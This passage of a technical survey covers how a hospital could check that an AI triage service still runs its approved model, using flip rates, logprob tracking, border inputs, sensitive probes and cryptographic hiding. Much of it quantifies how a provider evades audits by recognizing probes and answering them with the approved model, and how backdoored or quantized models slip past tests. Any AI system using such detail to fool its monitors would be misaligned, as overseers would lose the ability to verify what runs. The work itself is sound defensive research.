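|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both tests had some success with the 4-bit models but missed most of the 8-bit ones. Hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on them.

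The test in its current form doesn't suit the hospital's verifier. The verifier could collect 100 answers per probe in January, but it would still need the approved model in June to rank the tokens in new answers. The method therefore works best for models whose weights are public.

### Logprobs: KL and Hellinger distance

Suppose the triage model assigned probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to urgency ratings 2, 3 and 4 in January, and 60%, 30% and 10% in June. At temperature 0 it still answers "urgency 2", so the flip rate is zero even though the logprobs have changed.

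Two common measures compare the whole distributions. If pᵢ is the January probability of token i and qᵢ is the June probability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Hellinger distance are

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

Both are zero if the distributions are identical. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0, or about 0.027. The Hellinger distance is about 0.084.

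The Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, but the KL divergence is infinite if a token that was possible in January is impossible in June. This can easily happen because many services use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. If top-p sampling removes tokens with a combined probability of 5% and scales up the rest, the KL divergence becomes infinite, but the Hellinger distance is only √(1 − √0.95), or about 0.16.

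*servseal* measures the Hellinger distance over the full vocabulary. Its developer made known changes to GPT-2 and compared the results at 1,500 positions in a set of texts. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to GPT-2 | Mean Hellinger distance | Same top token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 100% | 27.83 |
| Top-p filter at 0.95 | 0.154 | 100% | 27.83 |
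| Temperature raised to 1.05 | 0.043 | 100% | 27.83 |
| 16-bit weights (bfloat16) | 0.035 | 96.1% | 27.68 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.168 | 77.3% | 32.03 |
| Smaller model (DistilGPT-2) | 0.272 | 62.8% | 44.04 |
| Wrong chat template | 0.907 | 3.7% | 35.10 |

The flip rate is 100% minus the third column. It would miss the top-p filter entirely, even though the filter shifted the distribution almost as much as 8-bit weights did. Perplexity can understate changes that the flip rate detects. In the last row, a wrong chat template (the formatting around each message) changed nearly every top token but raised perplexity less than switching to the smaller model did.

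The unchanged model scores exactly zero because these tests ran on an ordinary processor that gives the same result every time it repeats a calculation. The tests also used complete distributions, which commercial interfaces don't provide. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the OpenRouter platform, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

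### Tracking the logprobs of a single token

The method in *Log Probability Tracking* works with such partial lists. The auditor sends the same short prompt N times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output and its logprobs. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the auditor fills in the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher. It then averages each token's logprob over each period and calculates

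S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of different tokens observed. For the triage example, the January averages would be about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and the June averages −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. S is therefore about 0.19. A permutation test then shows whether a difference of this size could be due to noise. The January logprobs are all the verifier needs to store, so this method, unlike the rank-based test, does not require a copy of the model.

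To find out how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by ordinary fine-tuning, by LoRA (a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute), by removing some weights, and by adding random noise to the weights. The smallest fine-tuning change is a single training step on one conversation. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered versions.

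The researchers compared their method with the MMD test and with a standard set of 100 algebra questions. The AUC below is the probability that an altered model shows more drift than the original does when compared with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
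| MMD on text | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The difference in accuracy between logprob tracking and the algebra questions is small enough to be due to chance, but the cost difference is very large. Logprob tracking could also reliably detect when a model had lost about one in a thousand of its weights, while the MMD test needed half of them to be missing. It also detected the change from a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

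LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary fine-tuning step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. Because the amount of change per step varies this much, a verifier may not notice a short LoRA run.

### How much does production noise matter?

Other work from 2025 was less optimistic about both kinds of output. Zhu and colleagues cite it as showing that providers can evade detection by quantizing the model or substituting another at random. Chauvin and colleagues cite it as finding that logprobs are not deterministic in practice, so an auditor cannot simply check whether they are identical.

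Later results support the first concern. The rank-based test and the MMD test both missed most 8-bit substitutions, and the MMD test did poorly on TinyChange. But text is sometimes enough. In a simulation based on GPT-2, *servseal* used 5,000 single-token answers and detected the top-p filter and the small temperature change in every trial, with a 5% false alarm rate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later matched logprob methods on TinyChange using only text, by choosing inputs where two tokens are nearly tied.

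The disagreement over logprobs is only partly resolved. Logprob tracking shows that noise does not make logprobs unusable, because averages can differ clearly even when individual values fluctuate. The TinyChange experiments imitated a busy server by batching 16 test prompts with 48 requests from real users. This reproduces the effect of other customers' requests, but not of moving between different kinds of hardware.

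The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with public weights. Because they had no independent record of when the models had changed, they set a very strict threshold: drift had to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also pass a fixed minimum. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The survey therefore shows that logprobs on live services sometimes shift abruptly, but not how often the method is wrong there.

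### Calibrating the noise

The hospital's verifier can measure the noise in January, while it is sure that the approved model is running, by sending the whole probe bank several times and counting how often the answers differ from the usual ones. It should spread these runs over busy and quiet hours and every type of hardware the provider is allowed to use. Ten runs in one quiet hour could make the model look more consistent than it will be in June.

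Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of Nvidia graphics processor and compared the answers. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the MMD test flagged a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, and the rank-based test in 6% to 9%. A verifier that calibrates on one type of hardware can therefore expect more false alarms than it planned for if the provider moves to another.

If the provider may use two configurations, the verifier can follow Gao and colleagues and record a baseline for each, then fail the system only if it differs from both. This protects an honest provider but makes real changes somewhat harder to detect.

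The noise estimate is uncertain. If one run of all 2,400 probes produces 24 flips, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 1.5%. More runs narrow this range, though repeating a probe that always gives the same answer adds little.

### One audit of the triage model

Suppose the noise rate is 1%, the modified model flips 7% of answers, and the verifier fails the system if at least 7 of 200 answers differ. If each probe flips independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k flips is

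P(k) = C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k probes out of 200. For the unchanged model, p is 0.01, and the chances of 0 to 6 flips are 13.4%, 27.1%, 27.2%, 18.1%, 9.0%, 3.6% and 1.2%. Together they make up about 99.6%, so

false alarm rate = 1 − [P(0) + ... + P(6)] ≈ 0.4%.

For the modified model, p is 0.07. The chance of 6 flips or fewer is about 1.2%, so the detection power is about 98.8%.

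A different limit reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other:

| Fail at | Unchanged model fails | Modified model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more flips | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 6 or more | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 9 or more | 0.02% | 5.6% |
| 10 or more | 0.004% | 10.1% |

The best row to choose depends on what happens after a false alarm. If a false alarm only leads to a quick second test, the hospital may prefer a limit of 5. If it means switching off the triage system, 8 may be better. These figures are for one audit, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows each time the verifier repeats it.

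The rate at which an unchanged model fails depends heavily on the calibration. With a limit of 7 flips, it is 3.2% if the true noise rate is 1.5%, which would be consistent with 24 flips in calibration, and 10.9% if the true noise rate is 2%. The formula also assumes that each probe flips independently. A hardware change could disturb many nearly tied answers at once, which would make high flip counts more common than the table shows.

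Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A modified model that flips 3% of answers would fail the audit only 39% of the time. The verifier would need around 1,100 probes, nearly half of its bank, to bring both error rates back to about 1% or less. If a provider served the first modified model for a random half of requests, the average flip rate would be 4%, and the audit would catch it 69% of the time.

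### What a drift score means

A drift score is usually an average over probes, so it can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose the updated triage model gives the same ratings as before except on the four probes that describe a stroke, which it now rates "not urgent". The flip rate is 2%, and the system passes. Another update might fail because it moves eight borderline patients from "urgency 3" to "urgency 4", although that change is probably less dangerous.

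Zhou and colleagues' standard applies to every input, not to the average, so the verifier should at least report the largest change alongside the mean. It can also set separate limits for important groups, such as patients with stroke symptoms. Each group needs enough probes of its own, and every additional limit adds another chance of a false alarm.

A detected change may also be harmless. When Zhu and colleagues tested a live Mistral endpoint, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character and made the texts very different under the Hamming kernel. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test reported a difference in 21% of trials. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was probably just as superficial, since the tokens'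 text changed but their probabilities did not.

A real change in the model may not make it worse. In the GPT-2 tests, 16-bit weights changed about 4% of the top tokens but slightly improved perplexity. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39) between MMD and differences in accuracy on programming problems. In some pairs, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems but failed in different ways, so their answers were far apart despite similar accuracy.

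Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, harmless or not, because such changes can prevent researchers from reproducing results. They suggest using drift as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. For the hospital, that investigation would mean having clinicians read the flipped answers and retesting the system on cases whose correct urgency rating is known.

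## Choosing probes that reveal a change and look ordinary

An audit with 200 probes catches a modified model that flips 7% of the answers, but it usually misses one that flips 3%. More probes would help, but they cost money and use up the bank faster. The verifier therefore has good reason to look for probes whose answers flip more easily.

Hidden-probe attestation needs probes whose answers change when the model changes. It also needs the provider to treat those probes like any other request, instead of answering them with a saved copy of the approved model. These requirements can conflict, because whatever makes a probe sensitive to changes can also make it easier to recognize.

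### Inputs that respond to small changes in the weights

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presented one of the first methods for finding sensitive inputs. It is for a customer who owns an image classifier, keeps a copy, and rents a cloud company's servers to run the classifier, and who wants to know whether the company has changed the weights.

Let f(W, x) be the model's outputs for input x, with one number per class, where W is the list of weights. Someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW. Output i then moves by approximately

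fᵢ(W + ΔW, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ (∂fᵢ/∂W) · ΔW.

The gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W lists how far output i moves per unit change in each weight. The customer doesn't know ΔW in advance, but it can choose an x that makes these slopes large. He and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of an input as the sum of all the squared slopes:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a response to every change, because the effects of changes to different weights can cancel out. But if the weights change in a random direction, the average squared change in the outputs is proportional to S(x).

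For example, a toy model with two weights and one output might compute f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its slopes with respect to the weights are x₁ and x₂, so S(x) = x₁² + x₂². The input (3, 4) has a sensitivity of 25, while (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 1. The second input also cannot reveal any change to w₂, because it multiplies that weight by zero.

To keep the probe looking natural, the customer starts from an ordinary image v₀ and solves

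maximize S(x) subject to ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits how far the probe may move from v₀. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises S(x), keeping their values within the valid range. In tests on faces, traffic signs and other images, fewer than ten such probes detected the researchers' modifications more than 99% of the time, even when the customer saw only the top label. He and colleagues also expected the probes to look so much like common inputs that an attacker could not tell them apart.

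Computing the slopes requires the weights, which the hospital's verifier doesn't have. The provider could generate the probes, but then it would know them. The method better suits a company that runs its own model on someone else's servers.

### Border inputs

A verifier that sees only answers can instead look for inputs whose top tokens are nearly tied. These inputs are troublesome for a verifier that counts flips, but very useful for one that compares how often each answer appears. Chauvin and colleagues call inputs with tied top tokens "border inputs" in their 2026 paper on token-efficient change detection.

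Suppose that only two tokens are in contention and that their raw scores differ by a gap g. At temperature T, the model picks the leading token with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, so each has a probability of 50%. If a tiny edit to the weights widens the gap between the logits to 0.01, one token's probability at temperature T = 1 rises only to 50.25%, and the verifier would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the difference reliably. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the answer almost stops varying and a few samples are enough to notice. If the gap had already been 1, the model would have picked the same token practically every time at T = 0.001, both before and after the edit.

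Chauvin and colleagues put this in general terms with a signal-to-noise ratio. For a small change to the weights in direction h,

SNR² = hᵀ Jᵀ I J h.

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that supplies the signal by showing how much each token's probability changes when each weight changes. I is the Fisher information matrix, which accounts for the noise from random sampling by measuring how precisely a sample of answers reveals the underlying probabilities.

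With two tokens, the ratio simplifies to p(1 − p)d²/T², where d is the rate at which the change moves the gap. Lowering the temperature increases 1/T². If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. The researchers prove that the same is true for any number of tied tokens, unless the change moves all the tied scores equally.

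Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, though these should almost never happen because scores can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to the run-to-run noise of real servers. To find border inputs, the verifier sends many short prompts three times each at T = 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most of the commercial services they tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

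The verifier then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. In every later audit, it collects three new answers to each input and compares their frequencies with the recorded ones. If two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so three identical answers to a single input are weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to every one of the five inputs in only about one audit in a thousand.

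On TinyChange, the benchmark of slightly altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competitor that also used only text, a version of the MMD test at T = 0, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The claim that border inputs cut costs 30-fold comes from this comparison. When the model had changed by only a single step of fine-tuning, the method's AUC was still 0.87.

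The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% to 78% of the endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The other seven had no such direct confirmation.

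These endpoints were mostly cheap, because the researchers excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, since the verifier could not see the first token. The probes in the live survey were single tokens, which would look strange among patient descriptions. The hospital's verifier could instead look for border inputs among realistic descriptions, keeping those that the model sometimes rates "urgency 2" and sometimes "urgency 3". It would have to analyze these probes separately from the flip count, because even an unchanged model often changes its answers to them.

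### Specialized probes for language models

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the gradient approach to language models. Calculating slopes for billions of weights is slow, so ESF instead searches for text that makes the numbers entering the last layer as large as possible. In the toy model, each weight's slope is the number it multiplies. The last layer of a language model works in a similar way, so larger inputs give larger slopes. This shortcut reduced the time needed to generate a probe by about 70% on average.

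For each probe, the verifier records the 50 most likely next tokens and fails the model if it later produces a token outside that list. The researchers tested fine-tuned, backdoored and compressed versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The detection rate was as low as 43.4% with one probe, but with five probes it was at least 99.2% for every type of change.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, added a requirement that the unchanged model answer consistently. Their method maximizes

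‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of the next token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The first term measures how quickly the entropy changes with the weights, and the researchers prove that a large value guarantees a minimum amount of Fisher information. The second term penalizes unpredictable answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A border input has at least two equally likely answers, whereas a good RESF probe has one clear answer that a small change to the weights can upset.

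Five RESF probes detected the change 98.8% of the time after only ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data. The test can send each probe up to 100 times, so five probes can require up to 500 requests.

Both methods initially produced gibberish. Ordinary 20-token passages had a perplexity of about 20 in both papers, but RESF probes averaged about 5,700 and ESF probes about 5.6 million. A provider could easily filter out such text.

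Bai and colleagues then penalized probes for differing too much from the ordinary text they started from. Perplexity fell to 66, but one probe now detected only 27.6% of changes, and five detected 93.4%. Spreading the optimized tokens through a passage of about 100 tokens reduced perplexity further, to 43 for ESF and 32 for RESF. Both teams say the probes remained effective. But text with a normal perplexity doesn't necessarily resemble a nurse's notes.

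Bai and colleagues defend the less natural probes by arguing that cloud platforms mostly look for harmful or private outputs and don't check whether inputs read naturally. This may well be true of a careless provider, but an adversarial one has an obvious reason to start checking.

### Covering different kinds of change

A highly sensitive probe can still miss a change to a part of the model that it doesn't use, as the input (1, 0) does in the toy model. In an image classifier, many of the neurons, its internal units, output zero for any given image, and small changes to the weights that multiply those zeros don't affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore choose probes that together activate as many neurons as possible, each time adding the one that activates the most new neurons. ESF instead chooses probes that the model represents very differently from one another. Against one type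 of backdoor, this raised the detection rate with two probes from 61.6% to 88.2%.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe's sensitivity depends on the change made to the model. They tested five kinds of specialized probes on image classifiers. The average flip rates below are for two of them, sensitive samples (a later version of the VerIDeep probes) and IBSF probes (inputs on which several classes nearly tie).

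| Change to the classifier | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | IBSF probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 15.5% |
| Attack on one chosen image | 0.86% | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| Backdoor | 6.4% | 30.6% | 76.3% |
| A few flipped bits | 2.3% | 0.03% | 47.2% |
| Quantization | 21.1% | 18.8% | 61.0% |
| Removal of small weights | 11.6% | 9.7% | 61.4% |

The model's predictions flipped more often on sensitive samples than on ordinary images after two of these changes, and less often after the other four. Some of the changes were very small. In the first row, for instance, the researchers normally stopped fine-tuning as soon as one test prediction changed. A verifier that relied only on sensitive samples would do worse there than one that used ordinary images.

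In the GPT-2 tests in *Trust from afar*, whether the verifier detected a change depended mainly on the distribution it drew its questions from, and less on the kind of change. A simulated provider that switched between models could pass an audit made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed question exposed it. The backdoored model failed only on a question aimed at its trigger. For Hoque and colleagues' image classifiers, the kind of change also mattered a great deal, since the flip rate for ordinary images ranged from 0.24% to 21.1%.

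Some changes affect so few inputs that random probes rarely find them. If an update alters the answers for one patient description in 100, the verifier needs 299 random probes for a 95% chance of including at least one affected description. If it alters one in 1,000, the verifier needs 2,995, which is more probes than the whole bank contains. If a backdoor responds only to a particular 12-character code, ordinary patient descriptions will practically never reveal it.

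The verifier can reserve part of the bank for rare but dangerous conditions, unusual wording and triggers it has reason to suspect. These probes help detect changes the verifier has anticipated. They should also resemble requests the hospital might really send, or the provider may recognize them as probes.

### Why sensitive probes are easier to recognize

Hoque and colleagues prove that unusually sensitive probes can always be distinguished from genuine requests to some degree. Let s(x) be the probability that a modification drawn at random from some set flips the answer to input x. The excess sensitivity Δ is the average of s(x) over the verifier's probes minus its average over genuine requests.

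The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With P for the distribution of probes and G for that of genuine requests, the theorem is

TV(P, G) ≥ |Δ|.

For any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the input, the average over probes and the average over genuine requests differ by at most TV. The sensitivity s(x) is such a score, and its two averages differ by Δ, so TV must be at least |Δ|. In particular, if the probes had exactly the same distribution as genuine requests, they would also have the same average sensitivity.

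This sets a minimum for how well a provider could in principle recognize probes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of probes that the provider correctly identifies and the share of genuine requests that it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is at least (1 + |Δ|)/2 because TV is at least |Δ|. IBSF probes flipped 45.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for ordinary images, so |Δ| is 0.387 and the best possible balanced accuracy is at least 69.3%.

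In the experiments, recognition was far better than this minimum. The sensitive samples had an excess of 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9%, but a provider that knew the method recognized 99.8% of them. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of this success to traces left by the process of generating the probes, rather than to sensitivity itself. In these tests, the small edits that He and colleagues used to disguise their probes in 2018 did not keep them hidden.

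The theorem also applies to probes that the verifier selects without editing. A set of genuine patient descriptions that all lie on the border between two urgency ratings is statistically unusual, even if each one reads normally. Such descriptions would have no traces of editing, so they may be harder to recognize than the probes in these experiments, which all came from programs that optimize or alter images.

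Probes are rare among a service's requests, so a provider looking for them will also flag many genuine requests. These mistakes cost it little, because a provider that wrongly flags 3% of genuine requests can answer those with the approved model and still use the cheaper one for the other 97%.

### How many probes the verifier needs after filtering

If the provider recognizes a share d of the probes, and the modification would flip a share S of the answers, then the share of probes that still reveal the change is roughly

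p = (1 − d)S.

Hoque and colleagues measured this share directly on nine combinations of classifiers and image datasets, with 30 modified models for each. They then used the binomial formula to calculate how many probes the verifier would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten flips. The provider knows which kind of probe the verifier uses, except in the row marked as a mismatch.

| Probes | Flip rate before filtering | Share recognized | Flip rate after filtering | Probes needed for ten flips |
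|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.1% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.1% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 99.9% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 99.8% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 100.0% | 0.002% or less | at least 708,000 |
| PublicCheck (mismatch) | 29.4% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 66 |

Without filtering, producing ten flips would take about 22 queries on average with IBSF probes and about 141 with ordinary images. With filtering, ordinary images take fewer queries than IBSF probes. Filtering also reduces the IBSF probes' effectiveness more than the simple formula predicts, because the provider was especially good at recognizing the probes most likely to flip.

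The last row is an exception. The provider had learned to recognize MiSentry probes, but the verifier used PublicCheck. The provider recognized only a quarter of the probes, and the verifier needed 66 of them, less than a third of the number of ordinary images it would have needed.

Keeping the method secret helps with only some probes. When the provider had examples of the other four methods but not of the one in use, it still recognized at least 98% of the IBSF, SDBF and sensitive-sample probes, compared with 54% of the PublicCheck probes and 66% of the MiSentry probes. By the formula, about 13% of the PublicCheck probes would still reveal a change, nearly twice the share for ordinary images. The MiSentry probes would reveal a change about as often as ordinary images.

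Hoque and colleagues also tried to make the probes harder to recognize by tightening MiSentry's limit on how uncertain the model may be about a probe. On one classifier, this reduced the share of probes recognized from 95.0% to 72.4%, but it also reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.6%. By the formula, the share of probes that reveal a change would still rise, from about 1.3% to 4.9%, so some loss of sensitivity can be worthwhile.

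The researchers then designed their own method, MAZE, which also keeps the model's internal representation of each probe close to that of genuine images. Its probes flipped only 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images, so before any filtering the verifier would need 216 of them, compared with 221 ordinary images. But a provider that knew the method still recognized 76% of the probes that MAZE had successfully modified. At that rate, the verifier would need about 590 probes on average to get ten flips, compared with 143 ordinary images.

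These results come from image classifiers that return only a label, and Hoque and colleagues limit their conclusions to the methods, models and changes they tested. With language models, probes could be easier to hide because a verifier can phrase the same medical question in many ways, or easier to spot because the provider can read the text. *CertClaim* (2026), which deals with coding agents, reports a similar weakness in a language-model audit, where 4-bit versions of a model escaped detection once the provider recognized most of the audit's requests.

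### The triage audit when the provider recognizes probes

Some audit designs, such as *IMMACULATE*, assume that the server cannot distinguish the auditor's requests from those of normal users. The hospital example shows how much these designs depend on that assumption.

Suppose the verifier wrote all its probes from the same template of age, sex, symptom and duration, and real nurses write more varied notes. The provider recognizes 90% of the probes and answers them with the approved model. Those answers flip only 1% of the time, because of numerical noise. The other 10% of probes reach the modified model and flip 7% of the time. The average flip rate is

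0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 7% = 1.6%.

The verifier can now expect 3.2 flips in 200 probes instead of 14. With the limit still at 7, detection power falls from 98.8% to about 4%.

| Share of probes recognized | Average number of flips | Detection power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 8 | 69% |
| 75% | 5 | 24% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 100% | 2 | 0.4% |

In the last row, every answer comes from the approved model, so the audit cannot distinguish this provider from an honest one, and the detection power equals the false alarm rate.

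If the provider still recognized 90% of the probes, the verifier would need roughly 7,600 of them, more than three times its whole bank, to bring both error rates back to about 1%. Reducing recognition to 50% would raise the detection power to 69% with the original 200 probes.

### When many ordinary probes beat a few specialized ones

Suppose the verifier has specialized probes that flip 40% of the time on the modified model and, optimistically, only 1% of the time on the approved one. If the provider recognizes a share r of them, their average flip rate is r × 1% + (1 − r) × 40%. This equals the 7% flip rate of unrecognized ordinary probes when r is about 85%. The specialized probes work better only when the provider recognizes a smaller share than that.

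If specialized probes respond k times as strongly as ordinary ones, after subtracting noise, they lose their advantage once the provider recognizes more than a fraction 1 − 1/k of them. For the five methods that Hoque and colleagues tested, this break-even share ranges from about 46% for the sensitive samples to 86% for SDBF. A provider that knew the method recognized at least 96% of the probes in every case.

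A few specialized probes are the better choice against a careless provider. Five border inputs can track small changes at very low cost, and it doesn't matter that they look odd, because the provider isn't looking for probes.

Bruckner suggests rewording everyday questions for each audit to counter a cost-cutting provider that keeps a list of known audit questions. A short version with about 120 one-token queries had an equal error rate of 10.6%, somewhat worse than the full set. A request for a random number looks ordinary in a general chatbot but would stand out in a triage service.

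If an adversarial provider studies its traffic, the hospital needs many probes that closely resemble real patient descriptions. They should match nurses' notes in length, abbreviations, spelling mistakes and mix of symptoms. In CertClaim's tests, audit tasks were recognizable partly because they used the vocabulary of particular software projects. Hoque and colleagues point out that a real provider could also use timing and account history, which their figures ignore. For example, 200 descriptions arriving within a minute from an account that is silent for the rest of the month would stand out however carefully they were worded.

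Ordinary probes respond weakly to small changes. Hoque and colleagues' verifier would need, on average, more than 4,000 ordinary images to see ten flips after the lightest fine-tuning in their tests. In one *CertClaim* test that used token ranks, 400 prompts caught a 4-bit version of a model every time but a 6-bit version only 8.3% of the time. With 1,600 prompts, the detection rate for the 6-bit version rose to 91.7%.

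The hospital's verifier could therefore use ordinary descriptions for its main audit and a small set of border cases as a separate test with its own threshold. An unexpected result on the border cases would justify a closer look, but a normal result would be only weak evidence that the model is unchanged, because the provider might have recognized them. If the provider can recognize nearly every probe, better wording will not make the audit reliable. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a provider that switches models during audits, so the verifier would also need to hide the probes cryptographically or obtain proof of which model produced each answer.

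## Hiding the probes with cryptography or secure hardware

When careful wording isn't enough, the verifier can try to get answers from the model without letting the provider read the questions. Several methods do this, and they differ in the resources they need, how large a model they can handle, and whom the verifier has to trust.

### Who learns what from a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets from everyone else. In most proposals the provider is the prover, since only the provider has the weights. The provider needs to see the probe to run the model in the ordinary way and prove the result, so the proof doesn't hide the probe from the provider.

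*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for image classifiers. The model is written as y = f(x; w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the answer. The prover can hide x, w or both, and it publishes a hash of whatever it hides.

| Arrangement | What the prover knows | What everyone else sees |
|---|---|---|
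| Hidden input, public weights | Input and weights | Weights, answer, hash of the input |
| Public input, hidden weights | Input and weights | Input, answer, hash of the weights |
| Hidden input, hidden weights | Input and weights | Answer, hashes of both |

The prover knows everything in all three cases, so if the provider is the prover, hiding the input protects a probe from competitors and the public, but not from the provider. The provider also receives the customer's test set in Kang and colleagues' accuracy check. *NanoZK* (2026), a newer system for language models, produces proofs that can hide a prompt from outside auditors, but the provider still reads it in plain text.

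If the weights are public, the verifier can act as the prover by running the model on its own computer and proving that a recorded answer is correct while revealing only a hash of the probe. That would settle a dispute about the baseline. The hospital's verifier can't do this because it doesn't have the weights.

*P⁴Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for the related purpose of letting anyone check a model's benchmark score. It publishes the questions and keeps only the answers private. The provider submits a proof that its model's answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. The benchmark uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. The answers therefore stay out of training data, and the public doesn't have to trust the organizer's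 scoring.

This design doesn't suit a drift check because the provider can study the questions in advance, and the proof shows that an answer is correct, not which model produced it. Also, no formula certifies a triage rating as correct.

### Fetching a secret selection of answers

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one. Suppose a provider's database holds the urgency ratings 2, 3, 1 and 4, and the verifier wants the third. The verifier sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The encryption lets the provider calculate with these numbers without decrypting them, so it multiplies each rating by the number in the same position and adds up the results:

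2 × 0 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 1.

The provider ends up with an encrypted 1, which only the verifier can decrypt. Since the provider treated all four entries the same way, it can't tell which one the verifier chose.

Godinot and colleagues build their oblivious audit on this idea. With the triage model, it would work as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a large candidate set, say 100,000 patient descriptions.
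2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the verifier a short digest, which commits it to the table without revealing the contents.
3. The verifier secretly picks 200 descriptions and fetches their answers with PIR.
4. The verifier checks the replies against the digest, so the provider can't change the table during the audit.

The verifier sees no more of the model's answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider worried about someone copying its model.

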